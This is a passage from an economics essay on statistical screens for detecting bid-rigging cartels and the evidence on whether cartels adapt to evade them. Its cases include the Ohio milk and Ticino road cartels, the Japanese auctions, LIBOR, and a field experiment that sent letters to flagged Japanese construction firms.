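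The winning bid remains informative because the ring could disguise it only by charging less. But a high bid never proves collusion, since it may just reflect high costs. If bidders always formed a ring, the authority would always investigate, making the ring unprofitable. If the authority never investigated, bidders would always form one. So both sides act unpredictably. The bidders form a ring some of the time, and the authority investigates some of the time, more often when the winning bid is higher.

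The bidding ring in Lacasse's model needs to know in some detail what honest losing bids look like. The model covers only one auction, so it leaves out the problem of keeping members obedient from one tender to the next.

### Screens that cost the cartel money

Rescaling works for a ring that includes every bidder, but the dairies around Cincinnati also bid in distant school districts, where they faced honest rivals. In *Ohio School Milk Markets*, Porter and Zona (1999) compared the dairies' bids with a control group's. Hauling milk farther costs more, and the control group's bids rose with distance. According to Harrington, the bids of two of the three suspected dairies fell with distance. Porter and Zona attribute this to the dairies bidding high near their plants, where the ring faced little competition, and low farther away, where they had to compete.

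To pass this test, the ring would have to lower its bids nearby or raise them far away. Porter and Zona estimate that collusion raised prices by about 6.5 percent on average, roughly the cost of shipping the milk 50 miles. Suppose an honest dairy would bid 100 in a district 10 miles away and 106.5 in one 60 miles away. A ring that overcharges the nearer district by 6.5 percent and competes in the farther one bids 106.5 in both, so its bids no longer rise with distance. To make them rise as steeply as honest bids, the ring must cut its nearby bid to 100, which gives up the whole overcharge, or bid about 113 in the farther district and lose the contract. If it instead bid about 103 nearby, it would keep about half the overcharge, and its bids would rise about half as steeply as honest ones. Harrington expects a strategic cartel to make a compromise of this kind.

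This test is strong only where a ring dominates one area and faces outsiders in another. It also did not discover the milk cartel. The Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015) reports that executives of two dairies confessed in 1993, six years before Porter and Zona published.

Tests for a sudden change in price apply more widely, because every cartel forms in order to change the price. To pass, it has to raise the price slowly and give up profit while it waits. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, models a cartel whose customers grow suspicious when prices move. In the main numerical example the competitive price is 20, the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit is 50, and the risk from a price rise is:

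chance of detection in one period = 0.025 + 16 × (price rise ÷ 30)²

The 0.025 represents leaks and other causes unrelated to price. Detection is certain if the price rises by 7.5 or more in one period. The cartel in the example gradually raises its price to 37. The table below applies the formula without the 0.025 and assumes that the price rises from 20 to 37 in equal steps, a simpler path than the model's cartel would choose. The last column divides the lost profit by the full extra profit from one period of collusion.

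| Steps | Rise per step | Chance that the rises give the cartel away | Periods of extra profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 68% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 41% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 23% | 8.2 |

A cartel that takes 20 steps instead of 5 cuts its risk by two-thirds, but it gives up another six and a half periods of extra profit.

The formula favors cartels that raise prices slowly because it compares each price only with the one before. Harrington assumed that customers remember only the previous price in order to keep the model manageable. An authority that compared today's price with the price three years ago would see the whole rise, however small the steps, but it would have to rule out changes in costs over those three years as the cause.

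In *Cartel Pricing Dynamics with Cost Variability and Endogenous Buyer Detection* (Harrington and Chen, 2005), buyers have a longer memory. They judge each price change against the recent changes they remember, so a run of small rises gradually alters what they think is normal. The cartel first raises its price slowly, with little regard to costs. Once the price is high enough, it follows costs again, but sluggishly, which produces the low variance that the variance screen flags. To raise the variance, the cartel would have to pass on more of each cost change and risk the large price movements it was trying to avoid.

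A cartel has even less control over how it ends. Harrington and Imhof think a cartel's collapse is easier to detect than its start, because the members are no longer managing prices together. In their example, when drug suppliers to Mexico's largest public health provider stopped colluding, prices went from high and stable to much lower and more variable. Detecting a collapse helps an authority punish the cartel, but by then the buyer has overpaid.

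### Keeping members from cheating

A ring also has to make sure that its own members don't undercut the agreed winner. Harrington's survey states the condition for a ring that answers cheating with a price war lasting T periods:

(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (collusive profit − competitive profit) ≥ profit from cheating − collusive profit

The right side is what a member gains by cheating once, and the left side is what it then loses in the price war. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a firm values profit one period later. Suppose a member earns 10 per period under competition, 30 under collusion and 90 in the period when it cheats. It gains 60 by cheating and loses 20 in each period of the war. With δ = 0.9, a three-period war costs it about 49 and a four-period war about 62, so the cartel must threaten at least four periods.

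This condition limits how competitive a cartel can make itself look. In the 2004 model, the cartel stops raising its price at 37 because a higher price would make cheating worthwhile. If it could trust its members, it would raise the price to 46.

In a model by Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), cartel members are most tempted to cheat when demand is high, because a firm that undercuts the others wins more business. The cartel therefore has to charge less when demand is high than when it is low, while competitive prices in the same model would rise with demand. To pass a screen that checks for this difference, the cartel would have to cut its price when demand is low, because its members would cheat if it charged more when demand is high.

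Price wars can also be evidence of a cartel. Members who cannot observe one another's sales may be unable to tell whether a low price comes from cheating or from weak demand. Green and Porter (1984) show that the cartel may then have to start a price war whenever the price falls too far, even if nobody has cheated. A study of an American railroad cartel of the 1880s found ten price wars that costs and demand could not adequately explain. A cartel that skipped these wars would have steadier prices, but its members would have less reason to keep to the agreement.

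Marshall and Marx study a bidding ring that faces outsiders and never learns who won or at what price, so a losing member cannot tell whether an outsider or another member undercut it. Harrington explains why such a ring may have to place two bids close together to keep its members from cheating. To put this in terms of a tender, suppose the agreed winner wants to bid 118, but at that price another member would rather undercut it. The ring lowers the winning bid to 112, where undercutting is no longer profitable. If the other members then bid 122 or more, the winner will want to return to 118, and the others will want to undercut it again. One of them therefore bids just above 112, which stops the winner from raising its bid. If the ring spread its bids to look more natural, it would lose this safeguard.

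A ring of contractors in the Japanese town of Kumatori took the opposite approach to the same problem of stopping members from undercutting the chosen winner. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner learned from court documents that the ring told the losers what to bid but kept the winner's bid secret from them. Sometimes it set that bid far below the others. Suppose the work costs 100 and a member would lose 10 in future profit if the ring punished it for cheating. A member that knows the winning bid can go slightly lower and keep nearly the whole margin, so the ring can't safely charge more than 110. If the winner instead chooses its bid at random, a member that bids 115 earns 15 only when the winner bids higher. If that happens no more than two times in three, the member's expected gain is at most 10, which doesn't exceed its loss from punishment. The town published every bid, so the ring could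 punish even a cheat that failed to win.

This method leaves a gap between the winning bid and the rest, especially on large contracts, where the temptation to cheat is greatest. The gap is worth a lot to the ring. Kawai and colleagues fitted a model to its bids and estimated that randomising could raise profits by as much as 56 percent compared with bids that every member knew. If the ring had to close the gap to pass a screen for missing bids, at least one loser would learn roughly where the winning bid was. Going back to bids that everyone knew would cost it up to 36 percent of its profit. Secrecy has a price as well, since the Kumatori ring relied on an intermediary, who could become a witness. (A ring of stamp dealers used a taxi driver.)

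A cartel's internal discipline leaves less dependable traces than its prices do. Marshall and Marx predict two bids that nearly tie, but the Kumatori ring left a wide gap, so an authority that doesn't know how a ring works may look for the wrong pattern. Some rings also need less visible discipline, because if members can see every bid and identify any cheat, the threat of a price war may be enough to keep them from ever having to fight one. Buyers who publish bids give an authority the data for its screens, but they may also prevent the price wars that would have exposed the ring.

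### Careless cartels or a faulty test

Known cartels have tended to fail even the tests that are easy to pass. Bajari and Summers (2002), whom Harrington quotes, reported that bids had failed both independence and exchangeability in every case study of collusion they knew. Bajari and Ye likewise knew of no real cartel that had passed both. One explanation is that cartels are careless. Harrington points out that if a clever cartel would pass such a test, the firms that fail it may instead be honest, and the economist may have left something out, such as a subcontractor that two of them share. How an economist interprets a failed test therefore depends on whether they assume cartels are clever or careless.

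Cartels that imitate honest firms mainly make a pass on a screen less reassuring. Suppose honest firms fail a screen 5 percent of the time, careless rings fail it 90 percent of the time, and clever rings imitate honest firms and also fail 5 percent of the time. If every ring is careless, a failure multiplies the odds of collusion by 18, and a pass divides them by almost 10. If only one ring in ten is careless, a failure still multiplies the odds by 2.7, but a pass lowers them by only 9 percent. A failure would count in the firms' favour only if clever rings failed less often than honest firms, for example because they had made their bids too tidy. An authority can therefore keep using the screen to find suspects but should not use it to clear anyone.

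The case studies are also weak evidence that most cartels are careless, because they leave out rings that nobody suspected. The cartels they do include were not necessarily foolish either. The Ohio dairies rigged bids in the 1980s, before Porter and Zona had published their test. Cover bids are themselves a disguise. Bajari and Ye suggest that rings submit them because a procurement official might notice if a firm well placed to do a job did not bid. On this view, the rings had adapted to the official who read the bids, and left traces that only a later statistical test would find.

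Harrington gives some reasons to expect cartels to stay careless. New cartels keep forming, and managers in one industry may not hear about detection methods used in another. Those who learn about a screen by being caught learn too late to avoid it. These reasons are weaker for firms that bid to the same buyers year after year and know that someone has examined their bids. Kawai and Nakabayashi concluded that the firms they studied kept colluding after an intervention and changed their bids to hide the evidence.

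## The record of cartels adapting to screens

To show that a cartel adapted to a screen, an investigator needs to know when the bidders learned of it and how they bid before and after. The investigator also needs to know whether the buyer kept overpaying, because a ring that stops overcharging will pass the screen too. Few of the cases that economists cite include all of this information. In some, the bidders probably had another reason to bid as they did, and in the oldest, nobody has shown that the bidders changed their bids.

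### The identical-bid reports

In 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to send the Department of Justice any evidence of collusive or identical bidding. Robert Bicks, who later ran the Department's antitrust work, called most of what arrived "so sketchy as to be worthless". In the late 1940s Congress told agencies to refer any bids that seemed to break the antitrust laws. According to the Department, agencies had no expertise in those laws and referred many identical bids.

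In 1960 a grand jury in Philadelphia charged makers of heavy electrical equipment with rigging bids, including bids on sales to the federal government. President Kennedy responded in April 1961 by ordering federal agencies to report identical bids on any contract worth more than $10,000, within 20 days of the award. Many state agencies joined in, and the reports continued until July 1983.

In 2013 the OECD cited the programme as an example of firms evading a screen. It said that bidders learned the government was collecting identical bids and began to submit very similar ones instead, so the government ended the programme. The OECD gives no source or figures for this account.

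The officials who ended the programme gave different reasons. In *Executive Order 12430* (1983), President Reagan revoked Kennedy's order in a single sentence, calling the reports ineffective and a drain on resources that could prevent more violations elsewhere. He did not mention evasion. That October the Department told procurement officials that identical bids alone were not a strong enough sign of collusion to justify a formal investigation every time. In January 1984 it told Congress that it could not document "even one case" that had begun with a lead from the reports. The Department retold this history for the same 2013 meeting at which the OECD presented its version. It also warned there that effective cartels could foil screens, but it did not mention the identical-bid reports, which would have been the obvious example.

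The programme's reports would have missed most rings with an agreed winner, and included innocent ties, even if no bidder had known the reports existed. Seven years before the programme ended, Comanor and Schankerman (1976) argued in *Identical Bids and Cartel Behavior* that a small group of colluding firms is unlikely to keep up identical bids except in extreme circumstances. A ring that has already chosen a winner has no reason to tie, because a tie might give the contract to another firm. Identical bids do suit a ring whose members cannot pay one another and are willing to let a lottery divide the work, and the Department cites theoretical work in which identical bids are a cartel's best strategy. Honest firms can also tie, for instance when they resell a standard product at its list price.

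Yearly counts of ties and near-ties could test the OECD's account. If bidders had switched from identical to nearly identical bids, ties would have become rarer after April 1961, while bids within, say, 1 percent of each other became more common. A fall in ties alone would not be enough. Kennedy had hoped that collecting and publishing the reports would discourage identical bids, so a fall might mean that some firms had stopped colluding. The OECD's account is plausible, since changing a bid by a few dollars costs almost nothing, but the OECD gives it in one sentence without a source, and the people who ran the programme do not support it.

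Officials at the time expected bidders to react. In February 1983, the Interdepartmental Bid Rigging Investigations Coordinating Committee's *Suggestions for the Detection and Prevention of Construction Contract Bid Rigging* (1983) gave state highway departments a numerical screen drawn from past investigations. The screen applied to contracts with five or fewer bidders where the winning bid was above the engineer's estimate or within 5 percent of it. The committee saw a significant possibility of rigging if the second bid was within 6 percent of the winning bid, the third less than 9 percent above it, and the last no more than 17 percent above it.

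The careless ring in the earlier example bids 118, 122, 123, 124 and 125. Its second, third and last bids are 3, 4 and 6 percent above the winner's, so the ring fails the screen. If the last firm bids 139 instead of 125, almost 18 percent above the winning bid, the ring passes and the buyer still pays 118.

The committee had foreseen this, and it said that its percentages might not be valid for bids received after February 1983, the month it published them. This is good evidence that experienced investigators thought the screen was easy to beat, but it was a forecast, and they did not report any contractor who had beaten the screen.

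### The gap in Tsuchiura

In the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, the bids themselves look strange. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, studied about 400 auctions that the city held between May 2007 and October 2009. A typical auction had five bidders and a winning bid of about $98,000, and the city announced its reserve price in advance. Chassang and Ortner had already found evidence of collusion in these auctions.

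For each bid, the economists calculated how far it was from the best rival bid:

margin = (bid − lowest rival bid) ÷ reserve price

The margin is negative for the winner and positive for every other bidder. If the reserve price is 130 and the two lowest bids are 118 and 122, the winner's margin is −3.1 percent and the runner-up's is +3.1 percent. A near-tie gives two margins close to zero, and some near-ties should occur by chance when firms compete. In Tsuchiura there were almost none, and almost no winning bid came close to the reserve price.

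Ortner and colleagues suggest that the ring was avoiding scrutiny. Authorities that use variance screens look for bids that are too close together, so a cautious ring would tell its members to keep their bids apart. If it overdid this, close bids would become rarer than they are among honest firms. A shortage of close bids is also suspicious, because an honest winner would have asked for more if it could have done so without losing. The same economists have built a formal test on that reasoning.

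Ortner and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive", which may overstate its strength. The study of frozen perch that introduced the variance screen appeared in 2006, a year before the first of these auctions. Nothing shows that contractors in Tsuchiura had heard of it or thought anyone was applying it to them. Ortner and colleagues name authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as users of screens, but not Japan, though they do not claim the list is complete. Because the data cover a single period, they cannot show whether the gap opened after the bidders learned of a screen or had always been there.

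The pattern is also widespread, appearing in auctions held by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation and by municipalities in the Tohoku region. If the gap was a reaction to a screen, many separate rings must have heard of the screen and reacted in the same way. It seems more likely that Japanese rings shared a way of working that happened to leave a gap.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, three of the four economists who interpret the gap as adaptation to screens, have also proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on screening. In their account, a mediator coordinates the bids, as in the Kumatori ring described earlier. That ring left a gap to protect itself from its own members, and would have left the same gap even if no authority had examined the bids.

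The shortage of winning bids near the reserve price follows from the gap between the winning bid and the lowest losing bid, so it is not a second sign of adaptation. A losing bid must be no higher than a public reserve price to be valid. If the losing bids range from 97 to 100 percent of the reserve price and the winner stays 2 points below the lowest, the winner can bid at most 95 percent. Any ring that leaves a gap will therefore keep its winning bids away from the reserve price, whatever its reason for leaving the gap.

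In Japanese industries investigated for bid rigging, the gap was more common before the investigation than after it, which supports the view that the gap comes from collusion. This pattern fits less well with the idea that rings leave a gap because they fear scrutiny, since an investigation should have made them more afraid. But the investigation may have ended the collusion, and the gap with it. Tsuchiura is decent evidence of a cartel, but only weak evidence that the cartel was responding to a screen.

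### Ticino

Seventeen road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged virtually every contract from January 1999 to March 2005, yet most of them looked competitive on tests that adjust for costs. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) uses unusually good documents to reconstruct how the ring worked. The documents include the ring's written agreement, a three-page text of thirteen articles that members called the convention.

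Every firm had to attend a weekly meeting, and one that missed it without a good excuse could lose future contracts. Members announced all new public tenders and any private job worth more than 20,000 francs, then chose a winner for each. The convention listed the criteria, beginning with how much work each firm had already won and how far it was from the site. If members could not agree, they held a secret ballot in which the firms in dispute could not vote.

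The cartel's members worked out their bids much as honest firms would, then met to choose a winner and a price. Any firm whose bid was too low had to raise it. The convention required each losing firm to prepare its cover bid formally and be able to justify it from the tender documents.

Control of the asphalt supply kept members from breaking the agreement. Road builders have to lay asphalt within about an hour and a half of mixing, so they must buy it nearby, and twelve of the firms together controlled between 60 and 80 percent of the local supply. The convention forbade selling it to outsiders, so a member that broke the agreement risked having no asphalt to build roads with.

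This arrangement explains why the tests against costs worked so poorly. The first two criteria, workload and distance, are also the cost measures in Bajari and Ye's equation. The ring favoured nearby firms with little work, so it tended to give each job to the firm that could do it most cheaply. Imhof and colleagues found that these measures predicted both the winner and the order of the losing bids. The workload rule also reduced the need for side payments, because a firm that had just won a large contract was busy and the next job tended to go to another firm.

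Imhof and colleagues applied the two Bajari and Ye tests to pairs of firms in the cartel, which included every firm in the data. Only 17 of 103 pairs failed the test for conditional independence and 34 failed the test for exchangeability, so an investigator who went pair by pair would have cleared most of the cartel.

Seventeen of the 103 pairs failed the tests. If the economists used the usual 5 percent level and every pair was honest, only about five would have failed by chance. But Bajari and Ye found about the same share of failures in their own study, and they concluded that the firms there were probably competing.

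Imhof and colleagues estimate that the ring raised the prices the canton paid by at least 45 percent, compared with the 15 to 30 percent they report as common for such cartels. A rough check gives a similar figure. The cartel's lowest bids were close to or above the engineers' estimates, but after it collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below them. If a job that had cost 100 now cost 70, the cartel price had been about 43 percent too high. The engineers had come to treat the cartel's prices as normal, so comparing bids with their estimates would not have revealed the overcharge either.

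Imhof and colleagues describe all this as strategic mimicry of competition. The rule that losers must be able to justify their bids looks like an attempt to deceive the procurement officials who read the bids. The ring seems much less likely to have been responding to a statistical screen, because Bajari and Ye published their tests in 2003, four years after the cartel began, and the Swiss authority started developing its own screens only in 2008.

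The Ticino ring also didn't disguise the spread of its bids, which would have been the easiest thing to disguise. Simple screens based on that spread flag the ring, as Wallimann and colleagues showed. The invented bids below show how a ring can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

| | Competitive | Ring that keeps the order | Ring that rescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 145, 149, 151, 153, 156 | 145, 150.8, 158.1, 166.8, 176.9 |
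| CV | 8.0% | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| Relative distance | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Both rings overcharge by 45 percent and keep the firms in the order of their costs. The first raises the losing bids only far enough to protect the winner, so those bids bunch together, and the ring would fail both parts of the See-Gaster screen. A ring with statistical tests in mind would have spread its losing bids out. The Ticino ring matched its bids to costs, which was profitable in itself, and did not adjust their spread.

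The Ticino cartel most likely gave work to the cheapest firm to make more money, and its bids looked competitive on the cost tests as a result. A screen can therefore miss a cartel that doesn't know the screen exists. Keeping the cost tests secret would have made no difference, because no one in the cartel was trying to pass them.

### Merger thresholds

There is better evidence that firms respond to merger rules. In many countries, companies have to notify the authorities of a merger only if it is above a certain size. Ortner and colleagues cite Wollmann (2019) and Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) as finding that mergers and acquisitions bunch just below the sizes that would attract more scrutiny.

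Suppose the threshold is $50 million. If the rule had no effect on deals, there should be only slightly more deals worth between $45 million and $50 million than between $50 million and $55 million, because larger deals are a little rarer. If a researcher finds 60 in the lower band and 30 in the upper one, some companies have probably changed the price or structure of a deal to stay under the threshold, since they have little other reason to stop just short of it. The evidence is even stronger if the bunching moves when the government changes the threshold.

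The merger studies show firms adapting to oversight, and the evidence is stronger than any from Tsuchiura or Ticino. But those firms had an easier task than a cartel does. The threshold is public and exact, a company knows the size of its own deal, and staying below the threshold is usually legal. A bidding ring has to guess which features of its bids an authority will examine and where the cut-offs lie, and then its members have to coordinate the disguise. The studies show that firms will adjust when they know a rule and can easily satisfy it, but they provide little evidence of how well a cartel can work out an undisclosed rule.

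### Dealers and banks after exposure

In the early 1990s, dealers on the American stock exchange NASDAQ quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many of the most heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜. This kept the spread, the difference between dealers' buying and selling prices, at a quarter of a dollar or more. National newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. Within days, dealers in several leading stocks, including Microsoft and Apple, began to use odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

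The dealers could have hidden the pattern by using odd eighths regularly while keeping the quarter-dollar spread. For example, they could have quoted 20⅛ and 20⅜ on some days and 20 and 20¼ on others. That would have required closer coordination, because a dealer who used the wrong prices for the day would have undercut the rest. The dealers didn't do this, and investors gained because the spread narrowed.

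Other screens may not have the same effect. Newspapers had accused a small group of dealers, who then had good reason to fear an investigation however they quoted. A cartel that passes a confidential screen faces no such pressure. The case does show that detection can lead firms to give up an overcharge rather than only disguise it. An observer who looked only at the suspicious quotes could not have told which had happened, because the evidence that the dealers had given something up came from the spread.

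The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) is a more confusing example. It was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another, and lenders around the world used it to set the interest on loans. According to the OECD, Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012) compared the banks' quotes on each day and found that the coefficient of variation across banks was almost zero from early August 2006 to early August 2007, although the banks had different borrowing costs. The banks submitted their quotes under seal, yet they would all repeat one figure for days and then move to the same new figure on the same day. Abrantes-Metz and Metz thought explicit collusion was the more likely cause but left the final answer to investigators.

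The quotes abruptly began to differ in August 2007, at the start of the credit crisis, when lenders were beginning to worry about some banks much more than others. The change resembles a cartel's reaction to being watched, but it came before the researchers behind the screen had published anything on LIBOR. The press had little to do with it either. *The Wall Street Journal* questioned the banks' honesty eight months later, in April 2008, and suspected them of something different, quoting too low to look healthy. The dollar rate jumped over the following days, but by then the bankers' association that ran LIBOR had threatened to expel any bank that misquoted, so the banks may have been responding to that threat.

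Dealers and banks that changed their behavior so publicly are easier to study than a bidding ring. Newspaper reports give the exact day of the accusation, which is missing for the ring in Tsuchiura, and anyone could check the prices afterwards.

### The cartels that are missing

All these cases come from firms whose conduct somebody noticed, so they have the same bias as the measured accuracy of screens. Many other cartels may have gone unnoticed. Imhof and colleagues cite estimates that authorities detect and convict about 10 to 20 percent of cartels a year. At 15 percent a year, a cartel that runs for six years has a 38 percent chance of surviving undetected. The true detection rate may be even lower, since researchers have to infer it largely from cartels that authorities eventually caught.

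Evidence on how cartels adapt to screens is scarce and, worse, biased, because a ring that adapts perfectly submits bids that look honest, so nobody studies it. A ring that adapts clumsily leaves a new oddity, such as a gap where close bids should be, and economists may study it. Suppose 100 rings learn of a variance screen. Forty do nothing, 40 copy the spread of honest bids, and 20 push their bids so far apart that they leave a gap. Researchers can find the first group by its close bids and the last by the gap. Since 20 of the 60 rings they find have changed their bids, they conclude that a third of cartels adapt and that most of those do it badly. In fact, 60 of the 100 rings adapted, and two-thirds of those did it well.

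The Ticino case provides limited evidence about cartels in general. Because the ring wrote its rules down, economists know that it prepared honest bids first and then raised them. A ring that did the same without written rules would have left equally convincing bids but no explanation of how it produced them. Rings that keep no records may also be more careful in other ways, including how they space their bids.

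Cartels revealed by a confession are a better sample for judging a screen than cartels the screen found, because a member can confess regardless of how the bids look. Investigators can check how many of those cartels the screen would have flagged. The sample is still not random. Members who trust their cartel's disguise may see no need to confess, in which case the best-disguised cartels will be missing from this sample too.

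More bidding data will not reveal the rings that adapted well, because their bids look honest in all of it. To learn how rings adapt, a researcher has to choose firms before knowing how they will react, then follow all of them, including those that later look innocent. Such evidence exists from Japan, where researchers told some bidders, chosen at random, how their bids had revealed collusion.

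## A field experiment that told firms how they were flagged

In February 2019, two economists wrote to 107 Japanese construction firms whose bids had failed a new screen for bid rigging. Each letter explained the screen and showed the firm how its bids had failed. The firms were chosen at random from those that had failed, so any later difference between them and the firms that got no letter could be traced to the letters. *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) concludes that the firms that got letters changed their bids enough to pass the screen and went on colluding.

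### Near-ties in a scoring auction

The firms bid for work from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, which awards about 9,000 construction contracts a year, worth about $17 billion. Since about 2007 it has awarded almost all of them by scoring auction. Each bidder submits a price and a proposal, the ministry grades the proposal's quality, and the highest score wins:

score = quality ÷ price

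Quality grades start at 100 and averaged about 156 in the tenders the economists studied. The ministry also sets a secret reserve price. A bid above it is invalid, and the ministry either doesn't grade its quality or gives it the minimum of 100.

In slides for a talk on the experiment, Kawai and Nakabayashi give the bids for part of a bridge, with a reserve price of 192.1 million yen:

| Bidder | Price (million yen) | Quality | Score |
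|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170.2 | 144.7 | 0.850 |
| B (winner) | 171.0 | 160.5 | 0.939 |
| C | 171.5 | 156.0 | 0.910 |
| D | 173.0 | 155.3 | 0.898 |
| E | 193.0 | not graded | invalid |

Firm A asked for the least money but lost to B on quality.

The screen uses tenders in which the two best scores nearly tie. If firms are competing, each should win about half of its near-ties. Suppose a firm bids $1 million in each of 1,000 tenders, wins 200 and earns $50,000 on each, for a total profit of $10 million. If $1 million is its best price, neither cutting nor raising it by $1,000 can increase that profit. A cut would leave the firm earning $49,000 per contract, so it could win at most 4.08 more contracts. It therefore lost at most that many narrowly. An increase would leave it earning $51,000 per contract, so it would have to lose at least 3.92 of the contracts it now wins. It therefore won at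 least that many narrowly. Narrow wins thus make up at least 49 percent of its near-ties, and this minimum approaches 50 percent as the price change shrinks. Only one firm can win each near-tie, so if every firm must win at least about half, none can win much more than half.

This holds even if some firms are much stronger than others. A strong firm may win most of its tenders, but it wins and loses near-ties about equally often, so it counts equally towards the average prices of narrow winners and narrow losers. Under competition, the two averages should match.

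Narrow winners and narrow losers should also match on other characteristics. Chassang and Kawai describe an application to the Ohio milk cartel, in which current suppliers kept their districts. Around Cincinnati, narrow winners were far more likely than narrow losers to be the current supplier. Outside that area, where the dairies were not known to be colluding, narrow winners and losers were about equally likely to be the current supplier.

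### How a ring fails the test

The bridge tender illustrates how a ring would have to bid, though nothing suggests that anyone rigged it. Suppose a ring wants A to win at 170.2. B has a better proposal, so it must bid more than 188.8 to be sure of losing. If B bids 189, its score is only 0.1 percent below A's, but its price is 11 percent higher. If a ring often picks lower-quality winners, bidders that narrowly lose will tend to have much higher prices than those that narrowly win.

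To measure this, the economists calculate how far each losing bid's score fell below the winner's and how far its price exceeded the winner's, as fractions of the winner's score and price. They then estimate the average price difference as the score difference approaches zero. This estimate, called the intercept, should be zero under competition.

Kawai and Nakabayashi also run the comparison in reverse, on bidders that nearly tie for the lowest price. Under competition, these bidders' average scores should match if rivals' prices vary smoothly. Suppose the ring wants B to win at 171 and A bids 171.5. The prices nearly tie, but A's score is 10 percent lower. A would have lost clearly even at 165, so it did not need to bid that high. Kawai and Nakabayashi suggest that low-quality losers bid just above the winner out of caution. A ring that knew about this second test could pass it by letting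 those losers bid less, without giving anything up.

They tried both tests on Nippo, a large paving company that Japan's competition authority caught rigging tenders for a highway operator. The authority did not prosecute Nippo over the ministry's tenders, but news reports suggested that the collusion had extended to those too. In the year before the investigation, the intercept in the price test was 0.037, meaning that narrow losers asked for 3.7 percent more than the winner. In the three years afterwards it was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The score test gave −0.042 before and −0.014 afterwards, the latter again indistinguishable from zero. One firm is not enough to establish an error rate, but both results changed as they should when a cartel ends.

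### Choosing the firms and writing the letters

Kawai and Nakabayashi tested just over 4,000 firms that had bid on at least five of the ministry's tenders between April 2015 and March 2017. At the 5 percent level, 1,143 firms failed at least one test. Many of these firms could have been honest. In the price test, 15 percent of firms exceeded a threshold that 5 percent would exceed by chance, so up to a third of those failures might have been false positives.

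The economists then judged each firm's chart by eye and kept the 240 firms whose intercepts seemed clearly different from zero. They estimate that choosing 240 firms by statistical strength alone would have left about 2 percent false positives, and they expect judging by eye to do no worse, based on other research into how well people read such charts. If they chose badly, the list would include more honest firms, but the comparison between treated and untreated firms would still be fair because they assigned firms to the two groups at random after making the list.

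The economists randomized groups of firms rather than single firms, because firms that often bid together might show each other their letters. They sorted the 240 firms into 26 groups of frequent rivals, matched the groups into 13 pairs by location, type of work and size, and randomly chose one group from each pair for treatment. They redrew the assignment until the treated and control firms had similar winning bids and test results. The final assignment had 107 treated firms and 133 controls. Most were small, with perhaps 55 to 80 employees on average.

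The economists sent the letters on February 12, 2019. In each one, they explained the tests using Nippo's charts, then showed the firm its own charts and pointed out that these resembled Nippo's from before the investigation. They listed the tenders they had analysed so that the firm could see the result was about its own bids. They also asked whether the firm knew of such screens and whether screens could help it comply with the law. About a third of the firms replied.

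### What changed after the letters

| | Before the letters | After the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Price test, treated firms | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Price test, controls | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Score test, treated firms | −0.030 | −0.001 |
| Score test, controls | −0.024 | −0.015 |

After the letters, the treated firms as a group passed both tests. The controls, which received no letter, still failed the price test, but their score-test result weakened and was no longer statistically significant. Some weakening is expected in both groups, because firms selected for extreme results usually look less extreme later. The question is therefore whether the treated firms changed more than the controls did.

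Kawai and Nakabayashi calculated how much more the intercept had fallen in the treated groups than in the control groups. They then repeated the calculation for each of the 704 ways they could have assigned the letters while keeping the two sides balanced. If the letters had no effect, the result for the real assignment should look like any other. For the price test, it was at the 4.8th percentile, so about 34 of the 704 assignments would have shown as large a relative fall. For the score test, it was at the 72.3rd percentile, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Taking both tests together, 6.4 percent of assignments gave a more extreme result.

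The prices the ministry paid barely changed. Winning bids stayed at around 95 percent of the reserve price and losing bids at around 97 percent, with no break in February 2019. The quality of winning proposals did not change significantly either.

Losing firms in the treated groups did bid above the reserve price more often, an increase at the 96th percentile of the possible assignments. The average quality of losing bids also fell sharply, at the 2.3rd percentile, but this mostly reflects the same change, because bids above the reserve price are invalid and the ministry gives many invalid bids the minimum grade. The average losing bid could stay near 97 percent of the reserve price because a firm needs only a small increase to exceed it. If one losing bid in ten moves from 99 to 101 percent of the reserve price, the average rises by 0.2 points.

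### Why the economists infer concealment

When a bidding ring breaks up, prices usually fall, proposals improve and firms submit more serious bids. After the letters went out, prices and winning proposals stayed about the same, and more of the losing firms submitted bids that could not win. Kawai and Nakabayashi infer that the rings kept colluding and changed only their losing bids.

The bridge example shows why a ring would choose invalid bids. If A is the agreed winner at 170.2, the tender is a near-tie even when B bids the reserve price of 192.1, because B's score is still less than 2 percent below A's. If B bids 193, which is above the reserve price and therefore invalid, the ministry gives it either no quality grade or a grade of 100. With a grade of 100, B's score would be 0.518, about 39 percent below A's. The tender would no longer count as a near-tie, so the ring would pass the price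 test and A would still get 170.2.

A September 2023 draft of the paper (Kawai and Nakabayashi 2023) included more direct evidence of continued collusion. It compared the backlogs of narrow winners and narrow losers, meaning the value of the contracts each had recently won. When ring members take turns, the narrow winner tends to have the smaller backlog. The treated firms showed this pattern both before and after the letters when backlogs were measured over the previous 45, 60 or 90 days. The letters had not mentioned backlogs, so the firms had no reason to disguise them. This would be the best evidence, but it consisted of charts, and only three of the six time windows showed a visible gap. The April 2024 paper leaves it out. *A Field Experiment on Anticompetitive Behavior* (Nakabayashi 2024), a report to the research funder two months later, still cites a screen other than the disclosed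 one as showing that the treated firms were probably colluding.

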